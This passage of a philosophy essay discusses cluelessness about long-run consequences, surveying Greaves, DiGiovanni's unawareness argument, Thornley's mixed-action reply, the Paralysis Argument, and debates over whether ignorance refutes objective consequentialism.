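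Yim is probably right that few acts affecting other people are purely simple cases. But Greaves introduces the distinction as one between sources of cluelessness, and a single act can involve both. Helping the old lady changes which children are later conceived, which is the source Lenman relied on, and Greaves's symmetry argument still shows that this adds nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. The effect on the grandchildren has to be assessed separately, because we have some evidence about whether it is good or bad. Yim's argument therefore doesn't revive Lenman's original objection, but it does mean that answering Lenman isn't enough to show that helping is better.

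Saving a child is particularly hard to classify. Chappell treats it as an ordinary act whose long-run effects we know nothing about, while Greaves uses it as her main illustration of complex cluelessness. A commenter on Chappell's post says that saving a child also affects farmed animals, wild animals, economic growth and the climate, in ways that may be good or bad. Greaves's classification seems better, because pulling a drowning child out of a pond adds as many people to the population as preventing a death from malaria, even if it has no effect on health policy.

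A reply under the same post suggests treating these complications as further facts that are hard to discover, and maximising expected value over them too. This works if we can assign them probabilities, but the commenter had argued that no single set of probabilities is more justified than all the others. Clear examples of simple cases are therefore mostly artificial, like Lenman's beaches, or trivial, like moving a hand to the left.

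### DiGiovanni on possibilities we haven't thought of

With the bednets, we could at least say what the competing considerations were. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we often can't. A card player doesn't know which card will come next but can list all fifty-two. When we consider all the consequences of an act, some possibilities never occur to us, and we understand others too vaguely to say how good or bad they would be. DiGiovanni calls this "unawareness", and restates the argument from it in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* (2026), roughly as follows:

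1. To be justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could take every consequence into account, would assign it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect that either act would get the higher value, or that they would get the same value.
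3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is that coarse.
4. So we are never justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds.

Imprecision alone doesn't prevent comparison. DiGiovanni's *2. Why intuitive comparisons of large-scale impact are unjustified* points out that you can know the Eiffel Tower is taller than the Louvre without knowing either one's height. The argument needs our estimates to be so imprecise that they overlap. DiGiovanni supports this partly by citing how often people trying to do good have discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

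An obvious reply is that the possibilities we haven't thought of are as likely to favour one act as the other, so they cancel in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new possibility should change our beliefs about the others we have missed, which would break the symmetry. This is not convincing as it stands, because ½ can still be the right credence that a coin landed heads even though looking at the coin will change it. A clarification in the discussion of DiGiovanni's summary is more persuasive. We already have information about which way our estimates may be biased, but it points in several directions and we don't know how to weigh it. This is again complex cluelessness, but about considerations that nobody has identified.

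In August 2026 an online forum for effective altruists held a competition for critiques of the argument and received 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*) for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which contains probably the strongest reply so far. Suppose you are so clueless about some proposition X that your set of probability functions includes one that gives X a probability below 1 per cent and another that gives it a probability above 99 per cent. You can choose an action that saves 100 people if X is true, another that saves 100 people if X is false, or a third that saves one person for sure.

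Neither bet is better than the sure option on every function. If the probability of X is 0.5 per cent, for example, betting on X saves only half a life in expectation. The first premise therefore implies that you aren't justified in preferring either bet to saving one person. Yet whatever the probability of X, at least one of the bets saves 50 or more lives in expectation. Thornley thinks choosing the sure option would plainly be wrong, and concludes that the first premise is false.

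Someone who wants to keep the premise still has to deal with the option of tossing a fair coin and betting on X if it lands heads and against X if it lands tails. If X has probability p, this saves an expected 50p + 50(1 − p) = 50 lives, whatever p is. Tossing the coin is therefore better, on every function in the set, than saving one person. If the third premise is meant to cover coin tosses, this is a counterexample to it. If it isn't, the conclusion doesn't follow.

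Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, is uneasy about having to prefer the coin toss. Once the coin has landed, you are left with one of the bets, and you don't prefer either to saving one person. This is odd, but rejecting the coin toss means preferring, or at least allowing, an option that is worse on every function you take seriously.

The argument is harder to apply to real choices. Thornley cites a theorem that, under certain technical conditions, if an act isn't best on any function, some random mixture of the available acts is better on every function. Thornley claims that giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is such an act, because no amount of reflection would show that it is better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. Thornley later conceded in the comments that this test fails, since an act can tie for best without ever being uniquely best. For example, saving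 50 people for sure would tie with both bets when p is ½ and lose to one of them at every other value, but no mixture of the bets beats it on every function.

Thornley advises choosing an act that is uniquely best on at least one function. Clifton calls this "a very thin form of support", because the same act may be terrible on another function. The advice also doesn't settle the choice about bednets. Donating is uniquely best if the probability of overpopulation is 0.3, and keeping your money is uniquely best if it is 0.8, so the advice permits both.

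Combining acts may help more. Suppose giving the same sum to a family-planning charity would have an expected value of 8q − 3 lives, which is positive when overpopulation is likely and negative when it isn't. Splitting the sum equally between this charity and bednets would then save one life in expectation whatever the value of q, so it would be better than keeping the money on every function. Thornley credits Michael St. Jules with showing that a portfolio can be better than doing nothing even when no single part of it is. However, it is hard to find two charities whose effects offset each other so closely, including the effects that nobody has thought of.

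## Whether rival theories escape, and whether ignorance can refute a theory

Mixed portfolios of charities are for people who want to bring about the best consequences overall. Lenman advises us to stop trying, at least where the long run is concerned. He says an agent should "ordinarily simply not regard" unforeseeable effects as a moral concern. On the non-consequentialist views he favours, we should attend to projects and people closer to us and try to live virtuously, "with dignity and mutual respect". He grants that hidden effects matter, but only in the way that the effects of earthquakes and meteor impacts do. Hitler's crimes were terrible, but we can't sensibly bring them up when judging the character of someone who saved one of his distant ancestors.

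Chappell replies with a case in which the gods give you a magic box and tell you only that opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. Lenman seems to hold that you may be indifferent to the whole matter. Chappell thinks you should care a great deal which happens, even though your ignorance leaves you no reason to open the box or to keep it shut.

This seems right. If an envelope beside the box contained the answer, you ought to read it, and it is hard to explain why unless the holocaust already mattered morally. Lenman could reply that the envelope makes the effect foreseeable, or that he was talking only about praise and blame, but consequentialists can accept both points. They can even adopt his advice. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues start from the common-sense intuition that we should set aside consequences we are clueless about, and develop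 two formal rules for doing so.

Greaves argues that if we can't compare consequences, all plausible moral theories are in trouble, including non-consequentialist ones, because they all treat the goodness of consequences as at least one important factor. She notes that Smart, Shelly Kagan and Elinor Mason had said much the same, whereas Lenman, Cowen, Dorsey and Burch-Brown appear to regard the problem as specific to consequentialism. Suppose you believe you should keep your promises, never kill innocent people, and otherwise help others where you can. If you have £1,000 to give away and have promised it to nobody, you have to compare charities much as a consequentialist would.

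Someone with these beliefs still has one advantage over a consequentialist, since they can condemn the Holocaust without forecasting its effects. But many non-consequentialists think that killing an innocent person is permissible if it prevents a great enough disaster. If they count the disasters the killing actually prevents, their verdict on Hitler also depends on hidden effects. They can avoid this by counting only the disasters the killer had reason to expect the killing to prevent. Expected-value consequentialists avoid it in a similar way.

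Mason thinks the problem extends beyond morality. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), she concedes that we can't independently defend treating unforeseeable consequences as cancelling out. But she argues that practical reasoning is impossible without this assumption, so anyone who gives it up has to give up all of rationality, not just consequentialism. She compares it to induction, which P. F. Strawson regarded as part of what it is to be rational. Even a completely selfish person needs the assumption. Finishing your coffee before you leave for work might lead to a fatal accident or save you from one, and you have to treat these possibilities as balanced before you can decide by whether you want the coffee.

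### The Paralysis Argument

For a consequentialist, hidden effects that are equally likely whichever act we choose make no difference. Non-consequentialists can't always ignore such effects. MacAskill and Mogensen describe a brutal dictator who asks an arms trader for weapons to use in murders. If the trader refuses, the dictator will buy them from a competitor, so the murders will happen either way. Most non-consequentialists think the trader should still refuse, because it matters who does the harm as well as how much harm there is.

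MacAskill and Mogensen argue that this makes hidden effects a greater problem for non-consequentialists than for anyone else. Their Paralysis Argument relies on two common principles. One is that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and the other is that they are stronger than reasons to give people benefits of the same size.

In "The Paralysis Argument", MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. If you shake the box, you gain a dollar, but a low roll will save somebody's life and a high roll will kill somebody. It seems clear to them that, on standard non-consequentialist views, you ought not to shake it. Driving to the supermarket for milk is very similar. You gain a small benefit, and by changing who is later conceived, the drive will lead to some fatal accidents and prevent others.

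Suppose, with invented figures, that an act is expected to produce 10 units of hidden harm, 10 units of hidden benefit and 1 unit of visible benefit. The table compares this act with doing nothing.

| Option | Hidden harm | Hidden benefit | Visible benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act, with equal weights | −10 | +10 | +1 | +1 |
| Act, with double weight for harm done | −20 | +10 | +1 | −9 |
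| Do nothing | −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |

If you do nothing, just as much harm will happen. But you will merely have allowed it, so it doesn't get the extra weight, and doing nothing scores higher. The extra weight need not be large. If the hidden harm and benefit were 1,000 units each, giving harm 1 per cent more weight would yield −1,010 + 1,000 + 1 = −9 again. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that people who accept both principles should do as little as possible for the rest of their lives. They regard this as absurd and take it to show that some part of the usual non-consequentialist view must be given up.

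*Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on an effective altruism forum, suggests several ways out. One is that the hidden benefits may be far larger than the hidden harms, since many people live long and mostly pain-free lives. But if the hidden benefit is 30 units instead of 10, acting scores −20 + 30 + 1 = 11, and doing nothing still scores higher, at −10 + 30 = 20.

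Doing nothing still scores higher because MacAskill and Mogensen weigh benefits you allow as heavily as benefits you confer. They defend this with a case in which you have the only vial of a drug and can either use it to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. You should obviously let the five be saved. The reply therefore works only if an act is permissible whenever its total is positive, even when doing nothing would score higher.

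Another reply is that sitting still can sometimes make things happen, rather than merely allow them. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until they suffocate, you haven't merely let them die. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett held, roughly, that you make something happen if its explanation requires a fact about your behaviour that rules out most of the ways you could have moved. Exactly who is born in future depends as much on your sitting still as it would have on your driving, so on Bennett's account you make the resulting future happen either way.

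MacAskill and Mogensen answer that what is true of the whole future population may not be true of each person in it. They also think Bennett's account gives the wrong result about a man who lies daydreaming while settling dust completes an electric circuit and sets off a bomb. On that account he kills the victim, though it seems more natural to say that he lets the victim die. They are "not totally confident" that their argument supports immobility. If it doesn't, they suspect it requires something nearly as bad, such as never planning anything.

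Charlotte Unruh's reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) is better than either of these. Unruh explores the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it only when our behaviour increases somebody's risk of harm, judged beforehand. Driving to the supermarket may well lead to somebody's death in a century's time, but nobody can identify a person whose risk of harm it increases. The hidden harm therefore gets its normal weight, and the act in the table scores +1 again.

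MacAskill and Mogensen had rejected a similar reply because of a case from Frances Kamm. A town is considering an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. The ambulance may improve everyone's chance of survival, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong to use it. The case isn't decisive, since ordinary ambulances also sometimes kill pedestrians, and towns rightly buy them. The arms trader is a more awkward case for Unruh's view, because the sale doesn't increase anyone's risk if the dictator will get the weapons anyway. A defender of the view needs another objection to the sale, perhaps that the trader knowingly profits from murder, which isn't true of someone buying milk.

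Lenman can't easily use this reply. To say that the drive increases nobody's risk, we have to judge that the hidden harms are just as likely if we stay at home, and Lenman refuses to allow consequentialists that judgment of equal probability. The reply also covers only simple cluelessness. A donation that might enlarge the population may well increase some people's risks, and we don't know whose or by how much.

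The escape MacAskill and Mogensen prefer is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction. The intended benefits would then be large enough to weigh against the hidden harms. The forum post objects that a longer future is likely to contain more suffering as well as more happiness. If an act that makes a long future more likely adds 3 units of expected happiness and 2 of expected suffering, it scores +1 with equal weights and −1 if harm counts double. Even if the escape works, it permits only work for posterity, and non-consequentialists who take it can no longer complain that consequentialism is too demanding.

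Hájek concentrates on objective consequentialism, but he thinks that his problems about counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened) also affect a number of other moral theories, most obviously through the concept of harm. On one common account, you harm people only if they would have been better off had you acted differently. If there is no fact about what would have happened had you stayed at home, then on this account you haven't harmed the victim of a distant car crash. This would avoid paralysis, but it excuses too much. In one of Hájek's cases, a psychopath considers connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that billions will die if it lands heads. It isn't true that they would die if he connected it, only that they might. An account based on what would happen doesn't capture what is wrong with the act, so non-consequentialists also have to consider chances.

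Hájek adds a problem he calls "clumsiness". Suppose God tells you that reaching the pub at one particular millisecond will lead to a future full of Buddhas and Einsteins, and that arriving a millisecond later will lead to one full of Hitlers and Stalins. You couldn't time your arrival precisely enough to use this information, and neither could someone whose only aim was to avoid causing a fatal accident.

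### Would ignorance show that consequentialism is false?

Even if we are as ignorant as Lenman says, that may not show that consequentialism is false. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that the objection should be no more troubling for consequentialism than scepticism about the external world is for metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world exists independently of our minds. If realism is true, you could in principle have all your present experiences while dreaming. Someone might therefore argue that if realism is true, you can't know that you have hands. Since you do know this, realism must be false. Few people would be convinced, but the argument about Hitler has the same form.

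The two kinds of ignorance differ somewhat, because a sceptic points out only that you might be dreaming, whereas Lenman gives positive reasons to think that hidden effects often reverse our verdicts. His case is more like that of someone who learns that a drug has made half of what they see an illusion. They should stop trusting their eyes, but they have no reason to conclude that nothing exists outside their mind. Dorsey's comparison therefore still holds, provided that our grounds for accepting the theory don't come from the beliefs we have to give up.

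Chappell also compares cluelessness with scepticism, but he uses the comparison to deny that we are clueless. His 2026 essay, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, distinguishes questions that are extremely difficult from questions on which nobody could ever form a reasonable judgment. He thinks questions about long-run effects are usually of the first kind. He holds that we should be more confident that starting a nuclear war would be worse in prospect than that all the premises of DiGiovanni's unawareness argument are true. He also proposes that acts that look good in the short run are more likely to be good than bad in the long run.

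A commenter asks why we should trust Chappell over an imaginary opponent who thinks nuclear war would be good because humanity might survive it and become more peaceful. We can trust our judgment that jumping off a cliff is fatal, since evolution removed people who thought otherwise. Nothing similar has removed people with mistaken views about the very distant future. Chappell replies that one can ask the same kind of question about induction, or about any philosophical view. He is right that no argument will satisfy every doubter. But his proposal about the short and long run is an estimate of the same unobserved average that Burch-Brown's strategies depend on, and one can doubt that estimate without doubting induction.

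Chappell also argues that if we had no idea whether saving a child does more good than harm, that would be a sad fact about our situation, but not a reason to think that doing good doesn't matter. We have to settle what matters before we can ask whether we can track it. Changing our view of what matters so that we don't feel lost would be wishful thinking, he says, like inferring that determinism is false because we want free will and determinism would rule it out. He makes the same point with his magic box. No theory can guide you on whether to open it, but nobody concludes from this that holocausts don't matter.

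Critics can accept this about the box and still insist that people should usually be able to work out what a moral theory requires of them. Objective consequentialism fails that test if Lenman is right. Its defenders have to say that an account of what makes acts right need not be a method for choosing them. In chess, for example, the best move is one that secures the best result against perfect play, and this definition is correct even though players can seldom apply it directly. Critics then have to answer that morality is different, perhaps because we hold people responsible for acting wrongly, and it would be unfair to judge them by a standard they could never apply. Chappell's argument about what matters doesn't settle this, because critics can agree that distant holocausts matter and still deny that they determine which acts are right.

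Lenman's argument about Hitler relies on our certainty that he acted wrongly, not on a demand for guidance. A consequentialist can reply that we are sure only that Hitler's act was wrong given what anyone could expect from it. Someone who ranks acts by expected value can easily say this, and MIT OpenCourseWare's handout suggests that such a criterion may better reflect the subject of morality. But an objective consequentialist who gives this reply has to admit that when we confidently call the Holocaust wrong, we aren't using "wrong" in the theory's sense.

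Silva, in *Debunking Objective Consequentialism*, explains why that admission is a problem for objective consequentialism. Much of the theory's support comes from its ability to explain moral beliefs that almost everybody holds, such as the belief that genocide is wrong. But if the theory is true, he argues, these beliefs are unjustified, so they can be evidence for it only if it is false.

Silva thinks this holds even if an act's visible effects make it very likely that the act was wrong. He compares the belief that it was wrong with the belief that your lottery ticket has lost, which is very probably true but could easily have been false. Many philosophers would say you are justified in believing that the ticket has lost, so this step is disputable. But if hidden effects leave the probability near 50 per cent, the argument doesn't depend on the lottery comparison. Consequentialists who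 accept that we are this ignorant must have grounds for their theory that don't rely on verdicts about real acts.

Joe Slater, in *The Journal of Ethics* (2026), discusses two responses that may help. The first is to accept widespread ignorance and insist that the theory may still be true, which doesn't solve Silva's problem. The second is to consider "closed scenarios", cases described so that far-reaching hidden effects are impossible. Suppose the last two people alive are on a spacecraft that will fall into a star in an hour. One is in pain, and the other has a painkiller that she doesn't need. No later generations will exist to be affected, so a consequentialist can be sure that she ought to give the painkiller to the person in pain.

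Silva considers a similar use of imaginary cases but worries that it is circular, because we stipulate the consequences ourselves. The worry seems exaggerated here, since people who reject consequentialism would also say she should hand over the painkiller. But closed scenarios can count against consequentialism too. If there were six people on the spacecraft, and killing one would spare the other five an hour of agony, many people would say killing him was wrong even if it produced the best consequences. Consequentialists would then have to answer an older objection unrelated to cluelessness.

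Slater doubts that either response will satisfy many people, and suggests that our dissatisfaction may reveal something about what we demand from a moral theory. Objective consequentialists who rely on both responses can say what the woman with the painkiller should do, but they can't say whether Richard was right to spare Angie.
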